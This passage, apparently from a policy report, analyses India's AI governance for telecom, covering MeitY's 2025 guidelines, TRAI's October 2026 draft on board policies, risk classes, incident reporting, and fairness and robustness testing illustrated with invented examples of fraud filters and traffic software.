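The others are meant to make reports more honest and useful. Companies that reported in good faith would get some protection from liability. The agency would conceal who had reported, and all operators would use one set of categories for causes and severity. India would also share information with other countries through the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, from a research centre at IIT Madras, supports the case for common categories. It found that India's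 lack of a standard risk classification makes incident reporting unclear and inefficient.

Agarwal and Nene preferred a legal duty because voluntary reporting had produced little. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and volunteers, and they contain very little about failures inside telecom networks. Operators have reasons to keep quiet, including possible liability and damage to their reputation with customers. It can also be very hard to work out why a complex model failed.

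For the same reasons, the paper cannot show how much harm the gap does. It documents no AI failures in an Indian operator's network, and its 22 examples are illustrations. For instance, Agarwal and Nene argue only that a spam filter such as Airtel's could block legitimate messages. They acknowledge that data on AI failures in Indian telecom is scarce. The gap in the law is well established, but the number of people it affects is unknown and will probably stay that way until operators have to keep records.

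The paper's main remedy also might not cover its central example, slow service in a single village. Agarwal and Nene reject the EU's threshold because it would miss service that is degraded but still works, yet they would require reports only for incidents that regulators define as high-risk. TRAI's draft has the same problem because it limits reporting to serious incidents.

A deadline would also be hard to apply. The six-hour limit suits an intrusion, which someone discovers at a particular moment. Bias is usually found by comparing averages over weeks or months, and engineers can reasonably disagree about when a difference between two villages is too large to be chance. An operator that never made the comparison would have nothing to report.

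## National AI guidelines and the turn to sector regulators, 2025–2026

Avinash Agarwal, the DoT official who argued in 2025 that operators should have to report AI failures, also sat on the committee that wrote MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee agreed that India needed records of such failures, but it wanted companies to report them voluntarily. It left most binding rules to sector regulators, including TRAI, which now wants to apply the national guidelines to telecom.

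### From the January 2025 draft to the final text

The work began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee drafted a report, which MeitY opened to public comment on 6 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released AI governance guidelines*. The draft already contained the main idea of the final text, that ministries and regulators should coordinate their work on AI under common principles.

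More than 2,500 submissions arrived. In July 2025 MeitY formed a second committee, led by IIT Madras professor Balaraman Ravindran, to review them and write the guidelines. The committee included Agarwal from DoT, but no one from a telecom operator or consumer group.

MeitY released the guidelines on 5 November 2025, the date of the Press Information Bureau's official announcement, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The law firm AZB & Partners gives the same date in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), but Digital Policy Alert gives 4 November.

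The national guidelines were published in November 2025, but the official statement on TRAI's draft, as carried by Prokerala, dates them to February 2026. The mistake probably goes back to a Press Information Bureau explainer of 15 February 2026, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which describes them as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026". But the explainer links to the November document and summarises the same principles and recommendations. The government may have presented the guidelines again at the summit.

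### The seven principles

The committee called its principles "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short rules or sayings. It adapted them from an August 2025 report by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The last column of the table shows how each principle applies to a telecom network.

| Principle | What it asks for | A telecom example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | Trust in the technology, its makers, its supervisors and its users | Customers can rely on the spam warnings they see |
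| People First | Final human control, as far as possible | An engineer can cancel a shift of traffic between cells |
| Innovation over Restraint | A preference for responsible innovation when other things are equal | An operator tries a promising energy-saving model |
| Fairness and Equity | Design and testing to prevent bias and discrimination | Staff check whether a model gives some villages slower service |
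| Accountability | Responsibility that depends on each company's function, the risk and the care it took | The operator and its vendor know who answers for a bad forecast |
| Understandable by Design | Explanations for users and regulators, where technically feasible | A clinic can find out why a filter flagged its calls |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Safeguards, early warnings and efficient use of resources | An alarm sounds when traffic forecasts start to miss |

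The third principle, the most distinctive, applies only when all other things are equal, which they rarely are. An energy-saving model that cuts an operator's power bill may also cause a few more dropped calls in places with weak coverage. The principles include no rule for weighing the saving against the dropped calls, so two operators could both follow the guidelines and reach opposite decisions.

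This vagueness is partly deliberate, because the same seven principles have to work for hospitals, banks and schools. People who know each sector therefore have to turn them into specific duties.

### Three bodies without enforcement powers

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across the government. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it, and the suggested members include DoT and TRAI. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new AI capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. The AI Safety Institute, which already existed, would test AI systems, do research and draft standards with the regulators.

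The committee did not propose letting any of these bodies fine companies or approve their products. MeitY would remain the lead ministry, and existing regulators would enforce the rules in their own sectors. This would leave the central bodies much weaker than AIDAI, the statutory authority that TRAI proposed in 2023.

In April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that a newly formed Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers. This was more than the committee had wanted five months before. It is unclear whether the group is the proposed AI Governance Group under another name.

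### Existing law first, then voluntary measures

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at this stage, because existing laws covered many of the harms. Someone who uses a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video or recording, to impersonate another person can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. Consumer protection law covers companies that mislead customers about what their AI can do.

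Where a law had gaps, the committee preferred to amend that law. For example, it wanted the Information Technology Act of 2000 to define the roles of AI developers, deployers and users. The Act's term "intermediary" covers telecom operators, search engines and even cyber cafes. Intermediaries have some immunity for other people's unlawful content, but only if they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it. Many AI systems generate or modify content, so the committee thought the immunity would probably not apply to them.

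For the remaining risks, the committee relied mainly on voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and audits. Companies that adopted them could get public recognition, technical help or access to regulatory sandboxes. Competitors, civil society, regulators and parliamentary committees would pressure companies that broke their promises.

MeitY's guidelines also mention a schedule for compliance with these measures within nine to twelve months, which would be August to November 2026. AZB & Partners understood that MeitY would do this, but the committee wrote only that MeitY "may".

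The committee expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured, and expected sector regulators to enforce them. TRAI published its draft less than a year later, so it evidently does not think telecom needs a long voluntary period first.

### What the guidelines ask of sector regulators

According to the committee, India's general approach is to govern the uses of AI through sector regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology. The guidelines name TRAI among the regulators that should issue and enforce rules for their sectors and handle grievances. The guidelines are not law, so they could not give TRAI new legal powers.

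When writing rules, the committee said, regulators should prioritize real and present harm, or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and choose the least burdensome measure that works. It also advised them to avoid "compliance-heavy" requirements, such as mandatory approvals and licensing conditions, unless these are necessary.

TRAI's draft seems to follow most of this advice. It would require an operator's own officer to approve an AI system before use, so the operator could install a new traffic model without waiting for TRAI. The internal paperwork could still be heavy for an operator that uses hundreds of small models.

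The committee recommended requiring human oversight and other safeguards rather than only encouraging them, especially in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, it named telecom networks as an example of such infrastructure. People should be able to review or override an AI system's output at critical points before it causes harm.

But the committee accepted that direct human oversight does not work when a system acts too fast, as in high-speed share trading. It suggested automatic checks and "circuit breakers" that stop the system. Software that moves traffic among thousands of cells every few minutes poses a similar problem. An operator could limit how much traffic the software may move at once, or have it return to ordinary settings when dropped calls rise. These safeguards would probably protect callers better than having an engineer approve each new plan within those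 few minutes.

### A national record of AI incidents

The committee wanted a national database of AI incidents because India had little evidence of how AI was causing harm. Sector regulators or other authorised bodies could keep their own databases in a common format, and the national system would collect data from them. Companies, public bodies and individuals could contribute.

Reporting would be confidential and free from the threat of penalties. The committee hoped this would bring in more reports, which would show policymakers where harm was occurring and help them classify risks. CERT-In's existing system would help monitor weaknesses in AI systems in critical sectors.

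Two members, Agarwal and Ravindran, had already worked on the subject. The guidelines cite a paper on standard incident reports by Agarwal and Manisha Nene, and an incident reporting framework that Ravindran co-wrote for CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras. Telecom also had an early version of the common format, because DoT's Telecommunication Engineering Centre had published a draft standard for an AI incident database covering telecom and other critical digital infrastructure.

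The guidelines contain two definitions of an AI incident. The main text quotes the OECD's definition, which requires AI to have led directly or indirectly to a specific harm, such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. The glossary's definition also covers events in which a system malfunctions or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm".

If a model forecasts a crowd at the wrong stadium and an engineer notices before any calls drop, the error is an incident under the glossary but not under the OECD definition. Near misses like this are useful to study, but a regulator that collected all of them would receive far more reports. A voluntary database can leave open whether they count as incidents, but TRAI has to settle this if it wants operators to know when they must report.

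The reporting duty is also the clearest difference between the guidelines and TRAI's draft. The committee would have encouraged operators to report incidents, while TRAI would require them to report serious ones. TRAI has the better argument, because even with a promise of no penalties, operators would have other reasons not to report, such as liability to customers.

### The case for a light approach

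At the November 2025 launch, S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said the government's focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau.

The committee took this position because it thought that AI could bring large gains in productivity and public services, and that burdensome early rules could hold these back. Another reason was that voluntary measures are quicker to change than laws and can produce evidence for better laws later. The committee also favoured "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into software. *AI Governance in India* (Nandi, 2025) likewise described the planned approach as combining existing laws with technical tools that help detect problems and check compliance at scale.

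The government could also make binding rules without passing an AI law. By February 2026 it had used the existing Information Technology Act to make new rules on deepfakes and other AI-generated content, with shorter deadlines for removing it.

The argument from existing law is much weaker for telecom networks. An annex to the guidelines lists seven examples of AI harm and the laws that apply to them. The examples include deepfakes, misleading advertising, copyright infringement and discrimination in hiring. None involves a network or other infrastructure that works badly, as in the village with slow internet.

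Waiting for evidence is also risky when the evidence depends on voluntary reports. If operators report few failures, the government may conclude that there is little harm and leave reporting voluntary, even though other failures may have gone unreported.

The government acknowledged part of this problem. In its February 2026 explainer, the Press Information Bureau wrote that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable, that it is not clear enough how developers, deployers and users should share liability, and that users often have no effective way to complain.

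### The case for a binding law

By July 2026, Krishnan had become more open to a new law. He said the existing framework had been adequate for the first concerns about AI, which the government had dealt with by making new rules under existing laws, but that the threats were changing. "We may need to make a new law," he said, without giving a timetable (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

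This changed direction without quite contradicting the earlier position. The committee had rejected an AI law based only on its assessment of the risks at the time, and its long-term plan included new laws for emerging risks. Krishnan and his minister had also said they would consider regulation when the time was right.

On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further and said that India must regulate AI (Business Today, *‘Time has come’*, 2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). He was especially worried about deepfakes, which people believe and act on. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

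Vaishnaw kept part of the light approach. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI, called for a techno-legal solution and expected industry to take the main responsibility for managing the risks. He still seems to want companies to do most of the work, but supported by a law.

The paper had not appeared by 6 December, about a month after it was due. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). This explanation is reasonable, but the models will keep changing, so a government writing an AI law will always have a reason to wait.

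TRAI released its draft one week after the responsible minister had said that India needed an AI law, but the draft applied guidelines that had found no need for one. A new law could later give TRAI's requirements a firmer basis, or it could introduce different definitions and make operators redo some of their work.

Even so, TRAI had good reason not to wait. Vaishnaw and Krishnan spoke mainly about deepfakes and cyberattacks, and a law on these subjects might do nothing about a model that slowly worsens service across a region. The strongest case for binding rules in telecom is that some failures are visible only to the operator, which is true however dangerous the most advanced models become.

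### The financial regulators moved first

The Reserve Bank already had rules that it could extend to AI. Since 2016 it had expected banks to have board-approved cyber security policies, monitor their systems continuously and report incidents. In 2022 it added guidelines on digital lending, which require transparency, consent and accountability when software helps decide who gets a loan.

The August 2025 report that supplied the seven principles applied the same methods to AI. As MeitY's guidelines summarise it, the Reserve Bank's committee recommended that:

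- each institution's board approve an AI policy covering governance, the whole life of each system and the oversight of vendors, with a review every year
- cyber security procedures cover attacks on AI, such as tampering with the data that train a model
- institutions report AI failures through a system with several tiers, including cases of bias, decisions they cannot explain and unintended outcomes

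These were a committee's recommendations and did not by themselves bind banks, but they were far more specific than the national guidelines published three months later.

SEBI, the securities regulator, had collected information on firms' use of AI since 2019. In February 2025 it amended its regulations to make the firms it oversees solely responsible for the AI tools they use, including tools they buy from others. In June it published a consultation paper on guidelines for the responsible use of AI in the securities markets. Its general cyber security framework, which also covers trading algorithms that use AI, requires firms to assess their systems for vulnerabilities and submit compliance reports.

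TRAI's draft takes its principles from the national guidelines, but it resembles these measures more closely, and most of its methods have a precedent in finance. It would require a board-approved AI policy and incident reports, as the Reserve Bank's committee had recommended. It would also keep operators accountable for AI from outside suppliers, according to Free Press Journal, much as SEBI's rule does for financial firms.

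The methods may not work as well in telecom. A bank that uses AI for loan decisions records each applicant and decision, so it can compare approval rates between groups. A traffic model makes no decisions about named customers, and the people it disadvantages may never know a model was involved. The Reserve Bank's committee was right to list bias as something to report, but a similar duty in telecom would achieve little unless operators also had to compare places, as with the two villages.

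The Reserve Bank's committee also recommended tolerance towards first-time or one-off errors. The national guidelines noted this advice and left enforcement to each regulator, but stressed that the rule of law was paramount. AZB & Partners saw a difference between the two positions. Tolerance could make operators more willing to report errors. But a single error in a model that serves hundreds of millions of customers can do a great deal of harm, so TRAI would have reason to be less forgiving when an operator had skipped basic tests.

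### TRAI's steps towards the draft

TRAI began to set out its own position in 2026. In January its chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, called for risk-based rules. In February the India AI Impact Summit included a session on responsible AI in telecom.

Lahoti gave a fuller account on 14 September, at the COAI event where he asked whether staff could override a wrong decision and whether services would continue without the AI. According to The Pioneer, he said that automation should improve results without obscuring who is accountable, and that people should still oversee high-impact systems. He also warned that adding intelligence to a network must not create new single points of failure. For example, if one program controls traffic across a region, a crash or a bad update could disrupt every city there at once.

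He was also concerned about systems that label customers or calls as risky, which he said need suitable thresholds, safeguards and a way to review mistakes. A threshold is the score at which a filter treats a phone number as suspicious. In an invented example, a filter with a high threshold catches 90 of every 100 spammers and wrongly flags two clinics. With a lower threshold, it catches 97 spammers and wrongly flags ten clinics. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but measurement alone cannot determine how many wrongly flagged clinics are acceptable.

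Lahoti said that consumers' trust also depends on effective redress. The national guidelines recommend a complaints system separate from the incident database. The clinic would need both, because the database might help prevent another mistake but wouldn't get the spam label removed from the clinic's number.

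## The October 2026 draft: who is covered, board policy and risk classes

TRAI's draft would turn its chairman's general advice into duties for specific people at each operator. The board would approve an AI policy, a senior executive would lead a committee, and a designated officer would approve each AI system before use. Each operator would also rate the risk of its own AI systems, and much of the draft's effect depends on how well and how honestly operators do this.

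### Which companies and which software

The full title TRAI lists for the draft refers to AI in "Telecommunication Networks and Provision of Telecommunication Services", so AI that an operator uses for other purposes seems to fall outside the draft. A program that sorts job applications probably would not be covered, but one that decides which customers must pay a deposit probably would be, because it affects who gets service and on what terms.

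The draft covers companies licensed under either the Telegraph Act or the Telecommunications Act, according to Free Press Journal. The 2023 Telecommunications Act replaced the 1885 Telegraph Act, under which operators got their licences for decades. Because the draft covers both, an operator could not avoid the new duties by keeping an old licence.

A company with no retail customers could still be an operator under the draft, which also applies to bodies authorised only to build, run, maintain or expand a network. This group may grow, because on 5 November TRAI published recommendations on a separate authorisation for companies that provide satellite communication networks.

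The draft covers planned uses of AI as well as current ones, EconoTimes reports. An internet provider that has no AI today but intends to launch a chatbot next year would need a policy, a committee and a designated officer. This makes sense because the officer has to approve the chatbot before customers use it. But it is not obvious whether a plan begins when a manager suggests the chatbot, when the company budgets for it or when it signs a contract. The contract would be the easiest for TRAI to check.

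None of the press accounts gives the draft's definition of AI, which affects what counts as an AI system. In the stadium example, a trained model forecasts demand, but the ceiling of 85 per cent is a fixed rule that an engineer wrote. A narrow definition would cover only the forecasting model, which cannot drop calls by itself. A wider definition would cover everything from the measurements to the changed settings. The wider definition is better because the harm comes from the forecast and the rule working together. Under the narrow one, an operator could divide a risky system into parts that each look harmless.

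This problem will probably get worse. At the February 2026 summit, Lahoti described AI as a foundational layer that will be intrinsic to 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, according to Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* (2026). If most parts of a network contain AI, an operator will struggle to tell where one AI system ends and the next begins, or how many approvals it needs.

### The policy, the committee and the officer

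The board, or an equivalent body in a company without one, would approve the AI policy. Free Press Journal lists five subjects that the policy must cover. The examples here are illustrations:

- risk assessment, such as how staff decide between a medium and a high risk class
- approval before deployment, such as what the designated officer must see first
- data governance, such as which customer records a model may learn from
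- human oversight, such as who may cancel a shift of traffic between cells
- consumers' grievances, such as how a clinic gets a spam label removed from its number

If the board has approved the policy, directors can't easily claim later that AI was a technical matter nobody had told them about. But they could approve a vague policy copied from another company. A useful policy would set limits that someone can check, such as how many customers the operator may wrongly block and how quickly it must reconnect them.

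Thailand's AI guidelines for telecom licensees also involve governance committees and policies for the whole life of a system. They extend to staff training and telling consumers about AI, according to *Thailand Issues AI Guidelines for Telecom Services*, a page by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. Press accounts of what TRAI wants in the policy mention neither subject. Training would be cheap to add and useful, because an engineer who has never heard of model drift is unlikely to look for it.

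Kumar reports that each operator would set up an AI Governance and Safety Committee, with its board's approval, to review how the AI systems perform, identify risks and make sure problems are corrected. A senior executive would lead it, but the reports do not describe its other members. A committee of network engineers would probably notice dropped calls quickly but might not think to compare internet speeds in two villages, so someone who handles customers' complaints would be a useful member.

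The designated officer has the most specific power, because no system could start without this person's approval. The reports do not cover how senior the officer must be, or whether the officer may work for the team that wants the system. The officer's team matters because a head of network operations who has promised to cut the electricity bill would be a poor choice to approve an energy-saving model.

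The requirement for approval before use is also hard to apply to systems already running. Airtel launched its spam filter in 2024, so an officer appointed in 2027 could approve it only after it was in use. The final guidelines would need a date by which operators must review existing systems.

The officer may not be free to refuse AI for spam detection, because TRAI already requires operators to use it. An officer who thought the filter wrongly flagged too many clinics could still demand changes or a different product.

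### What the operator reviews each year

Press reports differ on the yearly review. EconoTimes reports that operators would review the policy at least once each financial year (April to March in India), while Kumar reports that the committee would review the AI systems that often. The draft may contain both duties.

Suppose a metro station opens beside cell B in May and the traffic model keeps forecasting the old demand. Directors who reviewed only the policy the following March might find nothing wrong with it, because the rules for approving models would still be sensible. A committee that reviewed the model itself would compare its forecasts with actual traffic and find the error.

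Even that would come ten months late. A yearly review suits the policy better than the systems. It can catch slow changes and forgotten software, but a model that makes a new plan every few minutes needs much more frequent checks.

### The three risk classes

Under the policy, each operator would class every AI system as high, medium or low risk. EconoTimes reports that the class would depend on the system's importance to the network and to providing services, its financial and operational outcomes, and its potential effects on consumers. Jagran's *AI के सुरक्षित इस्तेमाल पर TRAI सख्त* (2026), a Hindi version of a report by news agency PTI, lists essentially the same factors. Kumar mentions only the network and consumers.

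The second factor is the least clear, because "financial outcomes" could mean the operator's losses, its customers' losses or both. If it means the operator's losses, a system could get a high risk rating because its failure would be expensive for shareholders, even if few customers noticed. That might be a good reason for the company to be careful, but it is a weaker reason for a regulator to be involved.

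The reports mention no thresholds for the factors, no rule for combining them, and no duty that applies to only some classes. The officer would approve every system, and Jagran reports that TRAI stressed human oversight of all of them. EconoTimes calls the policies "risk-based", so operators are presumably meant to take more care with high-risk systems, but each operator may have to decide what that extra care is. The risk class also does not seem to determine which incidents reach TRAI, because that depends on a separate severity level assigned after the incident.

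In January 2026 Lahoti had outlined a sharper division, with regulatory oversight for high-risk uses and self-regulation for low-risk ones, according to Vision IAS's news summary *AI regulation in India should follow risk-based approach* (2026). The draft is stricter on low-risk systems, which would also need approval and oversight. It may be more lenient on high-risk systems, since the reports mention no role for TRAI before an operator switches one on.

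### Three systems classified

The table applies the three factors to a traffic management system, a fraud filter that can block a customer, and a chatbot that answers routine questions and takes complaints. The ratings are illustrative. The last two columns combine them in two reasonable ways. In the first, the highest rating decides the class. In the second, low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and the operator rounds the average to get the class.

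| System | Network and services | Financial and operational outcomes | Consumers | Class by highest rating | Class by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic management | High | High | Medium | High | High |
| Fraud filter | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Chatbot | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

Both methods use the same ratings in each row, but the class of two of the three systems depends on which method is used. An operator could follow the draft in good faith and get either result.

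Kumar suggests traffic management could be high-risk because a wrong decision could disrupt mobile service in an area. Its effect on consumers gets only a medium rating here because a congested cell usually inconveniences many people briefly.

Two careful operators could still disagree about whether to count their safeguards when choosing a risk class. Suppose one lets its software move any amount of traffic, while another limits it to 10 percentage points at a time. When the metro station opens, the first operator's software pushes cell B to 95 per cent of its capacity, as in the earlier example, but the second's pushes it only from 70 to 80 per cent. The second operator might reasonably class its system as medium-risk.

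But the second system looks safer only because of the limit. If the medium class led to fewer checks, and an engineer later removed the limit to relieve the crowded stadium cell, the system would be as dangerous as the first. It would be better to class a system by what could happen if its safeguards failed, and to count those safeguards in its favour when deciding whether to approve it.

**The fraud filter** is harder to class because its risk depends on what it is allowed to do. A filter that shows a warning on the screen leaves the decision to the person receiving the call. Some operators' systems block spam calls and messages before they reach subscribers, according to Board Stewardship's *Telecom Regulatory Authority Of India Proposes Amendment To Spam Call Rules*. A filter that suspends a customer's number goes further, since the customer can no longer make calls or receive the codes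 banks send by text.

It is hard to tell how common blocking is. In February, Lahoti credited AI with blocking hundreds of millions of spam calls a day, according to Digital Watch. TRAI's data for the June quarter give a similar figure, about 253 million a day, but this counts calls flagged as suspected spam, many of which may have reached the customer with a warning.

Suppose a filter wrongly suspends 200 of an operator's 100 million customers in a year. One operator might rate the effect on consumers as low, because 99.9998 per cent of customers were unaffected. Another might rate it as high, because each of the 200 people lost their phone service and perhaps access to their money. The second view is more convincing, especially if customers must wait days for someone to review the decision. It is also closer to TRAI's emphasis in 2023 on direct effects on people, as The Legal 500 summarises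 it.

The operators could also disagree about the network factor. A single wrong suspension does not affect the network, but a faulty update to a filter that checks billions of calls a day could block legitimate calls across the country. An operator that considered the whole system might therefore rate this factor high too.

**The chatbot** seems to belong in a lower risk class, which is where Kumar suggests putting chatbots that handle routine queries. If it gives the wrong price for a data plan, the customer can check the price elsewhere.

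However, many customers also use chatbots to complain. When TRAI proposed new complaint rules in May 2026, it observed that consumers increasingly used apps, websites, chatbots and emails to register and track complaints, according to Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI releases draft Telecom Consumers Complaint Redressal (fourth amendment) regulation, 2026* (2026). If a chatbot treats a complaint as a general question and never registers it, the customer may wait weeks while nobody works on it. An operator might still choose the low-risk class if its customers can easily reach a person, but it should probably choose medium if it has closed most of its other channels.

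A chatbot's risk class can also change as the operator adds functions. One that starts by answering questions about bills might later be able to change a customer's plan or cancel a SIM card. These powers make it riskier, so the operator should reassess its risk class whenever it adds a new one.

### Should operators classify their own systems?

The main objection to this arrangement is that operators may rate their systems too low. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, told the upper house of Parliament that the national guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). That assurance means little in telecom if an operator can avoid the restrictions by rating a high-risk system as medium-risk.

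The more duties TRAI attaches to the higher risk classes, the more useful the classes become, but the more tempted operators are to choose a lower one. If every system has the same duties, an operator gains nothing by choosing a lower class, but the classes also achieve nothing. If high-risk systems need months of extra testing, the classes matter a great deal, and operators have a strong reason to avoid the highest one.

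Operators may also choose the wrong risk class in good faith. Engineers who built a traffic model know how often its forecasts are wrong, but they may not know that it gives one village slower internet, so they would classify it based on the failures they had seen.

The best reply is that only the operators know their systems well enough to class them. A forecasting model might only produce charts for engineers at one operator but control thousands of cells at another. TRAI could not tell the difference from the product's name, and it would need a large technical staff to inspect every system. Waiting for TRAI to class each one could also delay useful changes, including repairs to a faulty model.

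This is a good argument for letting operators choose the class first, but a much weaker one for letting them make the final decision. Operators know most about the network factor, but a clinic that has lost its phone number or people in a village with slow internet may know more than they do about the effects on consumers.

TRAI could reduce the problem by publishing a short list of uses that are always high-risk, such as software that can suspend a customer's number or change settings across a region without a person's approval. Operators would still classify everything else.

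TRAI could also follow SEBI's example and ask operators for an inventory of their AI systems, with the class of each system and a short explanation. With only four large mobile operators, TRAI could compare the inventories fairly easily. If three operators classed their traffic software as high-risk and the fourth classed it as low-risk, TRAI would know which one to question. The reports on the draft mention neither a fixed list nor an inventory. A fixed list would probably help more, because operators would know a system's class before they bought or built it.

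### The burden on small internet providers

The draft would apply to far more companies than Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea and BSNL. India also has many small internet providers, some serving a single town, and the reports mention no exemption for them. According to EconoTimes, the draft does not estimate the cost of compliance.

Much of the cost would be the same however few customers a company had, so that part would cost small providers more per customer. For example, if a provider with 5,000 customers spent ₹10 lakh (1 million rupees) a year on its policy, committee, assessments and records, it would pay ₹200 per customer. If Jio spent a thousand times as much, it would pay less than ₹2 for each of its 514 million connections. Both spending figures are invented.

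The internal checks would also be weaker in a very small company. In a firm with two directors and ten employees, one person might approve the policy as a director, lead the committee as the senior executive and approve each system as the designated officer. The firm would then have all the required paperwork without anyone checking another person's decisions.

A small provider may also use AI without choosing to. Free Press Journal points out that Nokia and Ericsson are building AI into network equipment, so a company could acquire an AI system just by buying a replacement part. Its staff would then have to assign a risk class to software that only the manufacturer understands. The argument that operators know their own systems best is not very convincing for these companies.

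Exempting every small company would leave some people unprotected, although it would be the simplest solution. A small provider may be the only source of internet access in a remote valley, where a faulty system could cut off a clinic and a school.

It would be better to reduce the duties for companies that use only low-risk systems, whatever their size. They could adopt a standard policy written by TRAI and name one responsible person instead of forming a committee, but they would still have to record AI incidents. A small provider that used AI to control its network or disconnect customers would have the full duties, perhaps with an outside expert to check its risk classes. This approach would follow MeitY's advice that regulators choose the least burdensome measure that works. But it would give small companies a strong reason to call their systems low-risk, so it would work only if TRAI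 also published a list of uses that are always high-risk.

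## The October 2026 draft: tests before use and human oversight

TRAI's draft would require validation, conformity and impact assessments before an operator deploys or modifies an AI system, EconoTimes reports. Without such tests, the designated officer could not make a sensible decision about the system. People would also have to oversee the system while it is running, which is probably harder to do well because people are bad at noticing the rare mistakes of a machine that is usually right.

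### What the three assessments would have to show

Press accounts name the three assessments but do not define them. Kumar says they are meant to check that a system works correctly, produces fair results and can function reliably. In ordinary engineering usage, validation tests whether a system does its job in real conditions, conformity assessment tests whether it meets written requirements, and impact assessment examines who could be harmed and how badly. The table applies these meanings to two systems from earlier sections.

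| Assessment | Stadium traffic software | Fraud filter |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Forecasts stay close to actual demand on match days | The filter catches most known fraudsters and flags few honest customers |
| Conformity | No plan takes a cell above the ceiling of 85 per cent | The filter uses only permitted data and follows the board's policy on blocking |
| Impact | Who loses service if a forecast is wrong, and whether emergency calls still connect | What a wrongly blocked customer loses, and how soon the number works again |

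An operator could validate the traffic software in stages. Engineers would first feed it measurements from past match days that were not in its training data, and compare its forecasts with what happened. The software could then run beside the live network for a few weeks, producing plans that nobody carried out. After that, it could control a few cells at a quiet hour.

The earlier stages cannot replace the last one, which an operator in a hurry would be most likely to skip. Old measurements were taken under the old settings, so they cannot show how the network responds when the software starts changing those settings.

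The draft also calls for secure and lawful data handling, according to EconoTimes. For the fraud filter, this would presumably mean checking that the operator is allowed to use its call records for this purpose, limiting who can open them, and deleting test copies afterwards. Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom*, a summary of a session at the February 2026 summit, records a discussion of "privacy by design", which means building such protections in from the start. This is much easier than adding them to a filter that already depends on the data.

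### Testing a fraud filter for fairness

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, DoT's standards body, published a voluntary standard in 2023 called *Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The tester first assesses the risk of bias, then chooses fairness measures and sets thresholds for them, and finally tests the system in different scenarios. Setting the thresholds before testing matters because a company that has seen the results can pick a threshold its system already meets.

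Here is how an operator might follow these steps for its fraud filter, with invented numbers.

1. *Risk.* Migrant workers travel between states, change SIM cards and call many new numbers, so they can look like fraudsters.
2. *Measure and threshold.* The operator chooses the wrongful flag rate, which is the number of honest customers flagged divided by the number of honest customers. (Statisticians call this the false positive rate.) It decides that the rate for one group may be at most 1.5 times the rate for the other.
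3. *Test.* It runs the filter on 12,000 customers whom investigators have already sorted into honest and fraudulent.

| | Settled residents | Migrant workers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers tested | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudsters | 100 | 20 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Honest customers | 9,900 | 1,980 |
| Honest customers flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Wrongful flag rate | 1% | 5% |

The filter fails because an honest migrant worker is five times as likely to be flagged as an honest resident, far above the limit of 1.5 times. Of the 117 migrant workers it flags, 99 are honest. Most of the other figures look fine. The filter is right about 98.25 per cent of all customers, catches nine in ten fraudsters in both groups and wrongly flags the same number of people in each.

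The size of the test matters too. With 1,980 honest migrant workers in the test, the true rate of wrongful flags is probably between 4 and 6 per cent, so chance cannot explain the gap. If the operator had tested only 100 of them and flagged five, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 11 per cent.

The operator could stop treating recent travel as a sign of fraud, or demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, though it would then miss some fraudsters. The choice of measure is also open to dispute, since an operator might prefer that the same share of flagged people be honest in both groups. If fraud is more common in one group, an imperfect filter generally cannot satisfy both measures while catching the same share of fraudsters in each group. Under the standard's method, the operator must state its choice, which is useful, but TRAI would have to say which measures it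 accepts in order to compare companies.

Treating migrant workers fairly may require an operator to process more personal data, which conflicts with the data duty. The operator has no list of these workers, and to make one it might compare customers' home addresses with where they use their phones. Using a small sample of customers who agree to take part would be a reasonable compromise.

### Testing for robustness

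The Centre has also worked on a standard for assessing robustness in telecom networks, meaning a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs are wrong, missing or unusual. Press accounts of TRAI's draft do not mention either standard, so it is unclear whether an operator that followed the standards would satisfy the regulator.

To test robustness, engineers list the ways the inputs could go wrong, decide what behaviour would be acceptable in each case, create each fault on purpose and measure the result. For the traffic software, the list might include a failed base station, a crowd twice the usual size and false traffic from an attacker's phones.

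Suppose cell B is using 80 per cent of its capacity when its report fails to arrive, and the software records the missing figure as zero. The software then treats B as empty and moves traffic there equal to 25 per cent of B's capacity, which would bring the load to 105 per cent. Better software would treat the figure as unknown and move no traffic to B. The fix might take one line of code, but measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary days would not reveal the fault.

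### When a retrained model counts as modified

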